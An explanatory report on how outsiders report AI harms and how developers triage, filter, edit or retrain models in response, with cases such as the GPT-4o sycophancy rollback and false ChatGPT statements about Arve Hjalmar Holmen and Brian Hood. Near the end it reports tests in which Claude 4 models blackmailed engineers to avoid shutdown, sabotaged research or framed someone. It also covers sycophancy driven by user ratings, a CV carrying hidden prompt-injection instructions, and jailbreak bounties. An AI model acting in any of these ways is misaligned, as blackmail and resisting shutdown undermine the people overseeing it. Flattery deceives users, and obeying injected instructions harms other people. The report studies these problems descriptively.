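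That is impressively few, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. Someone running the system at the time would first have needed a reason to single out myocarditis. The tests also take longer to flag a small group than a large one with the same relative excess, which puts groups such as the few wheelchair users at a school at a disadvantage.

### Uneven reporting

Much depends on the assumption about reports per harm, and reporting rates can differ by much more than 25%. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied residents' reports to city services in New York and Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as others. In New York, areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population tended to report faster. A city that relied on report counts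 would underestimate the number of fallen trees in its poorer districts.

Liu and colleagues use duplicate reports to estimate how readily people in an area report problems. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there, and the speed at which further reports arrive shows the reporting rate. Suppose a city follows ten fallen trees in one district for five days each after the first report and receives 25 more reports. That is 25 reports in 50 days of observation, or one every two days, so the first report of a new problem there probably takes about two days to arrive. If another district produces only five more reports over the same 50 days, the delay is about ten days, and a lack of reports from that district is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. The calculation assumes a steady rate of reporting, and Liu and colleagues removed repeat reports from the same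 caller.

This could work for a robotaxi blocking a junction, which many people see, but not for a private chat that only one person saw. An alternative is to combine the reports with inspections, which are fewer but don't depend on who complains. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) recommends correcting for reporting rates in New York's complaint system before software uses complaints to set priorities, since the software would otherwise reproduce the bias.

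Severity also affects whether people report. The official guide to VAERS, the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, warns that the system receives reports of only a small fraction of actual side effects. The guide adds that people are probably more likely to report serious and unexpected events, even when those events are coincidental.

### Duplicates and false reports

Duplicates are useful for estimating reporting rates, but they inflate the number of events if nobody links them. Since May 2025, the public VAERS files have included follow-up reports about the same patient and dose, and the guide warns readers not to count these as new events. An administrator should keep every report, link those about the same event, and publish the number of reports and the number of events. Matching exact text will miss some duplicates. Security researchers suggested to Longpre and colleagues that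 software should compare meaning instead. Two similar reports may still describe separate events, so a person should check doubtful matches.

Coordinated false reports are harder to deal with. Dai and colleagues compare the risk to review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product's page with hostile reviews. Open systems accept false reports. According to HHS, a doctor once reported to VAERS that a vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and the report would still be in the database if he hadn't withdrawn it.

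Requiring proof would stop some of this, but it would also exclude many honest bystanders. A better remedy is to verify a random sample of reports from each group. In the loan example, suppose the charity's checks suggest that 60% of the reports from self-employed applicants are genuine, compared with 90% of the others. About 84 of the 318 genuine reports would then come from self-employed applicants, so their share falls from 35% to 26%. Their over-representation falls to 1.32, and after the same allowance for over-reporting, the minimum relative harm is only about 1.06, so the pattern nearly disappears.

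If verification is impossible, the administrator can at least calculate how much false reporting it would take to explain the result. Dai, Gradu and colleagues derive a minimum for the proportion of a group that has suffered harm:

(over-representation − false-report rate) ÷ (true-report rate − false-report rate)

The false-report rate is how often unharmed members of the group report, and the true-report rate is how often harmed members do. Both are multiples of the population's average reporting rate. With an over-representation of 1.5, a false-report rate of 1 and a true-report rate of 2, at least half the group has suffered harm. If a campaign raises the false-report rate to 1.5, that minimum drops to zero. These rates can't be estimated from the reports alone, so the formula mainly shows how much a conclusion depends on trusting the reporters.

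### Vaccine and aviation reporting

VAERS and the US Aviation Safety Reporting System both accept reports from anyone. VAERS staff look for unusual frequencies and follow up serious cases, without requiring proof that a vaccine caused the event. The aviation system's specialists read each report, remove anything that could identify the reporter, and can then send an alert to an organisation with the authority to act. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts since 1976, or about one alert for every 280 reports.

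The aviation system grew out of a crash near Washington in December 1974, when a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The government chose NASA to run the new system because the agency neither punishes pilots nor investigates crashes.

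Most aviation reports come from people who work in the industry, and protection from punishment encourages them to admit mistakes. A similar system for AI might help a robotaxi company's remote assistants, who could report a confusing question before it led to a violation. Bystanders usually have no mistake to admit, but they lack other people's reports to compare with their own. VAERS is a closer model for them, provided someone can supply the equivalent of the number of doses, which in the school bus case is the number of times the cars met a school bus.

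## How developers sort and rank the reports they receive

A developer that receives the school's report about Pico has to decide whether the problem is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. AI developers have borrowed much of their method for this from software security, where engineers have sorted bug reports for decades. The method works for some AI problems, but it works poorly for a wrong answer about nuts.

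### One report through triage

Suppose Pico's developer receives another report on the same day. A researcher has found that anyone with an account can read another family's calendar by changing a number in a web address. Both reports would typically go through these steps:

1. Staff log the report and acknowledge it. For security reports, OpenAI (2025) aims to do this within three business days, the same time that Anthropic promises.
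2. They look for duplicates. Another report naming the same web address is obviously the same bug. A different school's report about gluten may or may not have the same cause as the nut-free answer.
3. They check the scope. The calendar bug fits any security bounty, but the nut-free answer usually doesn't.
4. They try to reproduce the problem. The calendar bug works every time, whereas Pico may give an engineer the correct answer.
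5. They rate its severity, which affects how soon anyone works on it.
6. They assign it. The calendar bug goes to the team that runs that page. Pico's error could belong to the people who write its instructions, the people who choose its web sources, or another company that supplied the model.
7. They send the reporter a decision or a request for more information.

Chatbot errors are particularly hard to reproduce because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If Pico gives the wrong answer once in 50 tries, an engineer who asks ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. OpenAI's safety bounty covers attacks that hijack someone's AI agent, but requires the behaviour to occur at least half the time. A threshold like that saves staff time, but it measures how easily they can confirm a problem, not how much harm the problem does. If parents ask Pico 100,000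 allergy questions a year, an error rate of one in 50 means 2,000 wrong answers.

The engineer also can't tell from the transcript that the answer is wrong, since plenty of schools have nut-free kitchens. The developer can check its own rules to see who may read a calendar, but to judge whether Pico made a mistake, it has to find out from the school if the kitchen in Leeds is nut-free.

### Severity scores

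Many companies rate security bugs with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the rater answers questions about how hard the flaw is to exploit and about its effects on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each answer has a fixed number. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, the calculation is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

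exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × complexity × privileges needed × user interaction

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

If the impact is zero, the score is zero.

The calendar bug exposes private data, so C is 0.56. The attacker can't change or block anything, so I and A are 0, and the impact is about 3.6. Anyone with an account can exploit the bug over the internet without special skill, so the exploitability is about 2.8. The total is 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5, or "medium".

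In Pico's case nobody has read private data, altered anything or stopped the service. Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) are all 0, so the answer scores 0 even though it could kill a child. A robotaxi that passes a school bus would also score 0. A false answer doesn't count as a loss of integrity, because CVSS uses that term for unauthorised changes to data. Version 4.0, from 2023, can take danger to people into account, but it still applies only to vulnerabilities.

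Bounty platforms have simpler scales. Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's security bounty, rates reports from P1 (critical) to P5 (informational), and companies usually pay nothing for a P5. The rating is normally based first on the type of flaw, so a report that fits none of the listed types can easily get the lowest rating.

A scale for behaviour would need to measure how badly it hurts people, how often it happens, how many people it can reach and whether they can avoid it. The last factor matters most to third parties because, unlike a user who can stop using Pico, a child at the school can't stop other people from asking it about lunch.

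### Disclosure deadlines

Coordinated disclosure usually comes with a deadline. Anthropic, which uses its models to look for flaws in other people's software, has allowed 90 days before it publishes what it finds. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest from January 2027. If nobody answers, it will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Anthropic argues that the old deadlines were based on fixes being written at human speed and other people being unlikely to find the same bug, and that neither is still true.

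Under Anthropic's policy, these deadlines do not generally apply to reports that outsiders send to Anthropic. Its bounty rules also set no date for the written confirmation that those reporters need before publishing.

Deadlines work in security partly because publishing a flaw may help attackers, which puts pressure on the company. Publishing Pico's mistake mainly warns parents, so the school has little reason to keep quiet. It can still set a deadline for its next step, for example by telling the developer that it will write to a regulator if it has no answer within 15 days.

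### What the bounties pay for

| Programme | AI problems it pays for | What it excludes | Where the excluded reports go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Hijacked agents; other agent actions with plausible and material harm; some direct routes to user harm | Jailbreaks; breaches of content rules without demonstrable harm | Other reporting channels; occasional private bounties |
| Anthropic's public bounty | Weaknesses in infrastructure and code only | Jailbreaks, harmful content, false statements | A safety mailbox |
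| Google's AI bounty | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak private information or steal a model | Jailbreaks and alignment issues | Feedback tools inside the product |

SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini, and up to $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data. Bonuses can raise the maximum to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in text the AI will read) among the exclusions, probably because Google pays for what an attacker achieves with an injection, not for the injection alone.

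The companies give similar reasons for excluding behaviour. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it argued that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that it can fix directly, according to TechTarget. Google doesn't consider a bounty the right format for content problems. OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty partly reverses its earlier position. A flaw outside the listed categories may now earn a reward if it gives a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". So it helps to propose a specific fix, as the school did.

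Developers pay for some jailbreaks, but mostly through invitation-only programmes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the programme's questions about biological and chemical dangers. Anthropic started an invitation-only programme in May 2025 to test its defences. Both programmes concern deliberate misuse, so they offer nothing to someone harmed by an ordinary conversation.

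The wording of the rules also causes problems for non-users. OpenAI's flexible clause refers to "user harm", and it is unclear whether a child who never used ChatGPT counts. An earlier scope table from Google (2023) excluded false answers "in your own session" but covered injections into tools whose output affects decisions about "victim users". If a job applicant hides instructions in a CV so that an AI tool ranks it first, the other applicants lose out, but they may not count as "victim users" because they may never have used the tool. A sympathetic reviewer might accept both cases, but a third party can't count on that.

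Google's alternative, feedback inside the product, also assumes that the reporter has the product open. A non-user can sometimes work around this by creating an account and repeating the question. Asking the original user to send feedback from the original conversation may be better, since that gives the developer the transcript and usually the version. The three parents could each do this for the school.

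### How developers use feedback

AI companies use ratings both to find problems and to train models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how engineers take a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and train it first on examples of ideal responses, then through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The signals can measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

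OpenAI also uses ratings to decide whether to release a model. In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one. The company then compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product.

Few people rate anything, so developers also analyse conversations that nobody has complained about. Anthropic's system for this, Clio, sorts a batch of conversations into groups of similar ones, and Claude then writes a label for each group. Dai and colleagues explain that Clio uses k-means clustering, which treats each conversation as a point, with similar conversations close together. The method picks a set of group centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

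A developer could use the same method to group complaints about nuts, milk and gluten together. Someone would still have to check whether the complaints are true and whether they have the same cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Good ratings can hide a problem, as happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew after users complained. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing users over honesty or their interests. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

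The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not give the weights of its signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a medicine, and the model can write either a careful answer or a flattering one.

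| | Main signal | User rating | Score with 10% weight on ratings | Score with 50% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The main signal still prefers the careful answer in the last column, but it no longer has enough weight to decide the result.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could confirm this before launch. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company launched the model on the strength of the positive results despite the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

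OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, which is fast, although having a working older version available helped.

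Public complaints contained details that the tests had not revealed. Besides the posts about conspiracy theories and medication, VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. Dai and colleagues mention complaints about worse performance on quantitative tasks. They say OpenAI noticed because of the volume of posts, whereas OpenAI refers to "internal signals, including user feedback", so it is hard to know how much the public posts contributed.

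Dai and colleagues point out that sycophancy was unusually suited to social media because it appeared to affect everyone and the examples were often funny or alarming. An error that affects only one school's parents has neither quality. Even widespread changes can go unnoticed. OpenAI said afterwards that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, which found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Someone following the forum could have seen this growth almost as it happened, though the posts can't show how common such use was.

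OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behaviour problems block a release. It also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published during the rollback, that it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with flattery, which people may enjoy at first and later regret, but it does nothing for people who aren't users.

### What feedback shows about non-users

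Users may give higher ratings to behaviour that harms third parties. A user who asks for gossip about a neighbour may enjoy an invented answer and give it a thumbs-up. A robotaxi passenger whose car passes a school bus arrives slightly sooner and may give the trip five stars. If a developer trains on such ratings, it may reward behaviour that harms the neighbour or a schoolchild. The GPT-4o episode shows that a model can learn to please the person giving the rating while causing harm that the rating doesn't reflect. It isn't direct evidence about third parties, though, because the best-known complaints were about harm to users themselves.

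Analysing whole conversations is better in principle, because the text includes the neighbour's name. But a false accusation can look exactly like a true one. Clustering might show that many users ask about named private individuals. If staff then decided to check a sample of the answers, they would often need the neighbour's help to know what was true.

The most reliable protection is probably a specific test before release, like the one OpenAI promised for sycophancy. For example, the developer could ask the model about invented private people and count how often it makes accusations. Third-party reports are useful even when the developer can't resolve the individual case, because the developer can use them to decide what to test.

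### Response times and the flood of reports

When OpenAI launched its first bounty in April 2023, it accepted or rejected reports within two hours on average, according to Fortune (2023). Its 2025 policy aims only to acknowledge a security report within three business days. These figures don't show that OpenAI has become slower, because the first is the average time to a decision and the second is a target for acknowledgement. Neither covers complaints about AI behaviour. The closest evidence on those is the campaign group's test, in which 20 reports received one reply.

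Acceptance rates are harder to find. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* announces record payments without saying how many reports the company rejected. heise online's *Google* gives the totals as $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 the year before. An AI event in Tokyo in April 2025, open only to invited experts, produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. When Google announced its separate AI bounty that October, it said it had paid just over $430,000 in total for flaws in AI products. If that total includes the Tokyo rewards, nearly all of it came from that event.

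Since then, AI tools have made reports much easier to produce. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes a surge in submissions, many of poor quality or about flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in widely used software, stopped accepting new reports because of the influx, and that other organisations were overwhelmed. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google now wants short reports that contain little besides a way to reproduce the bug. Anthropic may close false or theoretical reports written by AI as "Not Applicable".

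However, many of the new reports are real. Partners in Anthropic's security programme found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November, and knew of repairs for 629, or about 12%. The true share is probably higher, since some reports were recent and projects may not announce every repair, but finding flaws has still become easier than fixing them.

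These figures cover security bugs, and no equivalent figures exist for complaints about behaviour. Still, the staff who read a third party's report may have become suspicious of long, polished submissions. If a school asks a chatbot to write its letter, the result may look just like those submissions. The letter should therefore begin with the date, the exact question, Pico's answer and the link.

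### Common rejections and how to answer them

| Reply | When it is reasonable | What to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | The developer is already working on the same behaviour | Ask whether the existing case covers this example, and how to learn the outcome |
| Out of scope | The programme covers only security flaws | Ask the staff to forward the report or name the right channel |
| Cannot reproduce | The report lacks details, or the behaviour has stopped | Say how often it happened in how many tries; ask how often the developer tried, and on which version |
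| Theoretical | Nobody has seen the behaviour in practice | Give a dated event with evidence |
| Intended behaviour | The system followed a published and lawful rule | Cite the law, or another of the developer's rules that the behaviour breaks |
| The user's responsibility | Only the user who chose the setting bears the risk | Explain that the person harmed did not choose it |
| Possible with other tools | The complaint is about information that is easy to find elsewhere | Show what this system did and whom it harmed |
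| Better than humans | The comparison covers the same behaviour and similar exposure | Ask for the figures, and whether a repair is available anyway |

A "duplicate" reply can mean that a fix is already under way. In May 2026, Anthropic warned that it would probably close new reports about a weakness in Claude Code, its programming tool, as duplicates if a larger repair already in progress would fix the problems they described. But security staff define duplicates by cause, and a developer that doesn't yet know the cause of a behaviour may treat two different problems as one. The reporter should ask the developer to test the new example before closing the older case.

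Anthropic's rules also apply the "user's responsibility" reply to cases where someone lets Claude Code edit files without asking and other software on the computer then runs those files. The reply is fair if the user loses their own work, but much less convincing if the software then sends false invoices to a stranger.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which predate its separate AI bounty, excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools. This exclusion makes sense for an answer anyone can find with a search engine, but it is a poor reply to a person whom a chatbot has defamed, who is harmed even if someone else could have written the same lie.

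"Intended behaviour" is the hardest reply to overcome, because the developer decides what it intends. Published rules help users challenge that reply. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update came out, so users could point to a rule the model was breaking.

The claim "better than humans" comes from Waymo's side of the Austin dispute, not from the bounty rules. Even if it is accurate, it describes the cars' average safety. A fleet could pass school buses less often than human drivers do and still have a specific fault that its engineers know how to fix.

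## Why a fix can cover the reported case and miss the rest

The easiest way for a developer to check a fix is to repeat the reported case. If Pico stops telling parents that the kitchen in Leeds is nut-free, its developer may think the problem is solved. But the school also wanted the fix to stop wrong answers about milk, wrong answers in Polish and wrong answers to questions no parent has asked yet, and a fix can pass the developer's check without stopping any of these.

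### One cause out of several

Suppose Pico gives ten dangerous answers to every 1,000 allergy questions. Eight come from out-of-date web pages, and two happen because Pico guesses when it finds no page. All three of the school's reports involve an old page. The developer makes Pico ignore old pages and repeats the three questions, and Pico gets them all right. The errors from guessing remain, and the retest misses them because no report involved a guess. Pico may guess more often now that it has fewer pages to use.

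Similarly, in Austin, Waymo corrected a conflict in its software, but a remote assistant's mistake later sent a car past a school bus.

### Filters that match words

A filter that looks for particular words can miss the same question worded differently. In January 2026 Google removed AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, from some searches about liver tests. The Guardian had found that the summaries gave normal ranges without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so people with abnormal results could think they were healthy. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), Google removed the summaries only for specific phrases. "What is the normal range for liver blood tests" no longer produced one, but "lft reference range" did (LFT stands for liver function test).

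TechBriefly (2026) reports that the summaries for the reworded searches were also gone within hours of the Guardian's story. Google may have dealt with the whole topic or added the newspaper's examples to a list, and repeating those examples can't show which. Google told The Independent that it does not comment on individual removals and that its clinicians had found the information accurate in many instances. The British Liver Trust (2026), a charity that had challenged the summaries, called the changes "an important first step".

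### The false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

A developer can also stop a false answer by changing where the chatbot gets its information. Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian who holds no public office and has never faced a criminal accusation. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. According to the complaint that noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, filed for him, the story gave his home town and the number and sex of his children correctly, and the age gap between the invented victims was close to the real one. Holmen was using ChatGPT himself, but he was most frightened that other people might read the story and believe it.

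Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. On 20 March 2025 noyb took the case to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, relying on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples) until it gave accurate results about him. It also asked for temporary limits on OpenAI's use of his data and suggested a fine.

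By then ChatGPT had started searching the web when someone asked who a person was. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) confirms that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports OpenAI's response that the case concerned an earlier version and that it had since updated its models. DLN News reported that a couple of later searches on Holmen's name produced other false statements, though not about murder. DLN News gave no details, so this is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if the web search had removed the accusation without making ChatGPT reliable about Holmen.

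noyb objects that the false data may still be in the model, and that Holmen can't be sure it has gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole thing. It is not obvious that there is a false record to delete. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, published in October 2026, describes hallucinations as newly generated content, not copies of errors in the training data. On this view the model never stored a sentence about Holmen's crimes. It has a tendency to complete a question about a little-known Norwegian with a crime story, and that is harder to locate and remove. Jansen also asks whether every invented statement about a real person counts as personal data, which affects whether the GDPR applies at all.

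Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken over the case. noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing, so no regulator has yet decided whether the web search was a sufficient correction. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI has promised Canada's privacy commissioners to clarify how users can contest the accuracy of ChatGPT's information. That may make complaining easier, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI has to do in response.

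### The names ChatGPT would not write

OpenAI used a cruder fix for Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had claimed that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days. In April 2023 the company agreed to filter out the false statements, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). By mid-2023, ChatGPT was cutting off its responses whenever Hood's name came up.

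In late November 2024, users noticed that the name "David Mayer" had the same effect. Users and journalists then found four more such names: Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. When 404 Media typed Turley's or Zittrain's name anywhere in a prompt, ChatGPT answered "I'm unable to produce a response". Ars Technica attributed this to a fixed filter that stops the model's text before it reaches the user.

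Some of the people on the list had good reason to complain. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, an American law professor, and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article. But Turley said he had not sued and OpenAI had never contacted him. ChatGPT still answered questions about Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, so the list doesn't match the lawsuits. OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the list. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* interprets the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance legal threats. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied there that the filter began with Hood's settlement and exists to prevent false statements about people, and both explanations could be right.

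"David Mayer" turned out to be a mistake. OpenAI told The Guardian, "One of our tools mistakenly flagged this name," and lifted the block.

### What a block leaves in place and what it costs

A block doesn't change the model, so the false statement may return if the developer drops the filter or people reach the model by another route. The name filter affected only the consumer apps, not OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build products on its models (Willison, 2024). If a recruiter had used software built on the API, the filter would not have blocked a false statement about a job applicant. This gap in the filter doesn't show that the models behind the API were still producing such statements.

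A correction could let ChatGPT give the true story. The table compares the two for Hood. The pupil is invented, and the entries for the correction assume it works perfectly.

| Request | With a block on the name | With a corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| What was Brian Hood's part in the bribery case? | No answer | He exposed it |
| Did the mayor of Hood's town go to prison? | Possibly the old falsehood, if the answer doesn't name him | No |
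| Sort a class list that includes a pupil called Brian Hood | No answer | The sorted list |
| Any of these, in another company's product | No protection | Correct, if the product uses the corrected model |

Much of the harm from blocking a name falls on other people who share it. Ars Technica estimated that hundreds or even thousands of people may be called David Mayer. While the block lasted, they would have struggled to get ChatGPT's help with a CV or letter containing their own name, and their teachers would have had trouble with class lists. People who share the name had no part in the original dispute, so they are affected third parties of the fix. ChatGPT would also probably have failed to summarise news articles that mentioned any of the blocked names, and outsiders could exploit the filter to disrupt other people's sessions.

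The person the block protects loses something too. Turley's column about the block, quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), is subtitled "How I Was First Defamed and then Deleted by AI". OpenAI had acknowledged the problem in an earlier dispute over a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, the company argued that it couldn't correct the date, and couldn't block it without blocking everything else about the person.

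### Editing a fact inside the model

Researchers have tried to do what OpenAI said it could not, by changing a few of a model's weights so that one fact replaces another. An early method called ROME treats a layer of the model as a memory that turns a key, the signal for a subject such as Brian Hood, into what the model recalls about that subject. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that ROME installs each new association with a "rank-one update", which looks like this:

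new weights = old weights + u × vᵀ

For an incoming key k, the edit changes the layer's output by u × (v · k), where u and v are lists of numbers and v · k is larger the better k matches v. A question that begins with Hood's name produces a key that matches v, so the edit takes effect. "Who went to prison over the bribery?" starts from a different subject, so its key may hardly match v, in which case the model answers as it did before.

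This may help explain an early result from RippleEdits, a test with 5,000 edits. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that change the weights carried an edit through to fewer than half of the related facts. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. ChatGPT does something similar when it searches the web before answering, so the fix that noyb considers incomplete may have been more reliable in practice than editing the weights.

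*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested model editing on the kind of error a developer would want to correct. The researchers took questions that Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model, had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers, and checked the results with a standard question-answering test. The editing methods did worse on this test than on the ones editing researchers normally use. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* mentions that editing success can decline with natural questions, freely written answers, and many edits in a row. A developer editing a public chatbot in response to complaints would face all three conditions.

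### Making a model forget

Another approach, called unlearning, trains a model to stop producing certain text. The simplest version reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the unwanted text less likely. But the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 100%, so making one answer less likely makes others more likely.

Suppose a model accuses Hood in one wording 60% of the time, accuses him in another wording 30% of the time, and declines to answer the remaining 10%. Unlearning then removes the first wording completely. If the other two responses keep their proportions, the model now accuses him in the second wording 75% of the time and declines 25% of the time. The fix still passes the developer's test, because the test checks only for the first wording.

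*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) studied this in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers taught it a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers, using six training orders. They then made it unlearn one harmful answer and tracked all three responses. Whether the other harmful answer faded too depended on the order in which the model had learned the three responses. So even a developer that reuses an unlearning method can't assume it will get the same result, and a third party usually knows nothing about a model's training history.

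A model trained to forget a fact can also still reveal it in another language. *OFMU* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on facts about invented authors, using paraphrases, questions that needed two or three steps of reasoning, and prompts in a second language. Two of the more balanced methods, NPO and SimNPO, did worse on the multi-step and second-language questions. Another kept the model useful but removed too little of the target information, and simple reversed training damaged the model's general abilities. The paper's own method balanced forgetting and usefulness most consistently, though its developers ran the comparison. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) warns that a fact removed under one form of question may still be recoverable through related facts.

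Unlearning can also create new faults. In tests for *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), older methods often made the model give generic or invented details in place of correct ones about authors it was supposed to remember. A company that used such a method to remove a false claim about one person might create false claims about somebody else, who would have no reason to check. The paper's alternative, which changes the model's behaviour only when a question concerns the material to forget, avoided this side effect but sometimes failed to suppress that material completely.

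### Training on cases that resemble the report

The same problem arises with behaviour broader than a single fact. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenes much like those in the tests. In each scene, the assistant could have misbehaved but did not. Across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

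Results were much better when the assistant's answers discussed its values and its reasons for declining, with the rate falling to about 3%. Results were similar with datasets of equal size, so the improvement probably didn't come from extra training. The rate fell to about 1% with almost three times as much text.

In a third dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice. This dataset contained no such scenes, but it achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of that larger amount. The model trained on it also did better in a broader automated audit.

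By contrast, training on look-alike scenes lowered the scores on the original tests without reducing misbehaviour in audits kept out of the training. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenes, and it then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues consider look-alike training risky because it can make a test useless as a warning while most of the underlying problem remains.

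The original fault probably had a similar explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour used ordinary chats, and it didn't carry over well to agents that use software tools. Adding tool descriptions to the training tasks substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tasks didn't require tools. So a fix in a company's chatbot may not work in its agent, even if both run on the same model.

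### Updates that undo a fix

Even a fix that generalises well may not last, because developers keep training their models and deployers often fine-tune them. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, a small, old model. One edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple. All the edits worked at first. The researchers then trained the model on unrelated material, such as web text and film reviews, and compared the edited facts with 100 they had left alone.

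The model generally forgot edited facts more readily than unedited ones, though facts edited with one method lasted about as well as unedited facts in three of the four kinds of training. Recall of the unedited facts fell from 100% to about 80% after the editing itself, then stayed there. When Wen and Zhang restricted later training to roughly the last eight of the model's 48 layers, the edits survived as well as everything else. A developer that records where it made a correction may therefore be able to protect it. However, these edits replaced true facts with false ones, so genuine corrections might last longer.

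Corrections about private individuals may be especially fragile. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that surviving edits typically involved common words such as "English" and "piano", while lost edits tended to involve rarer ones. When an edit was lost, the original answer didn't always return. In one case the model answered "Paris", the edit changed this to "Philadelphia", and further training changed it to "London". Someone who checks only whether the old accusation has come back could miss a new one.

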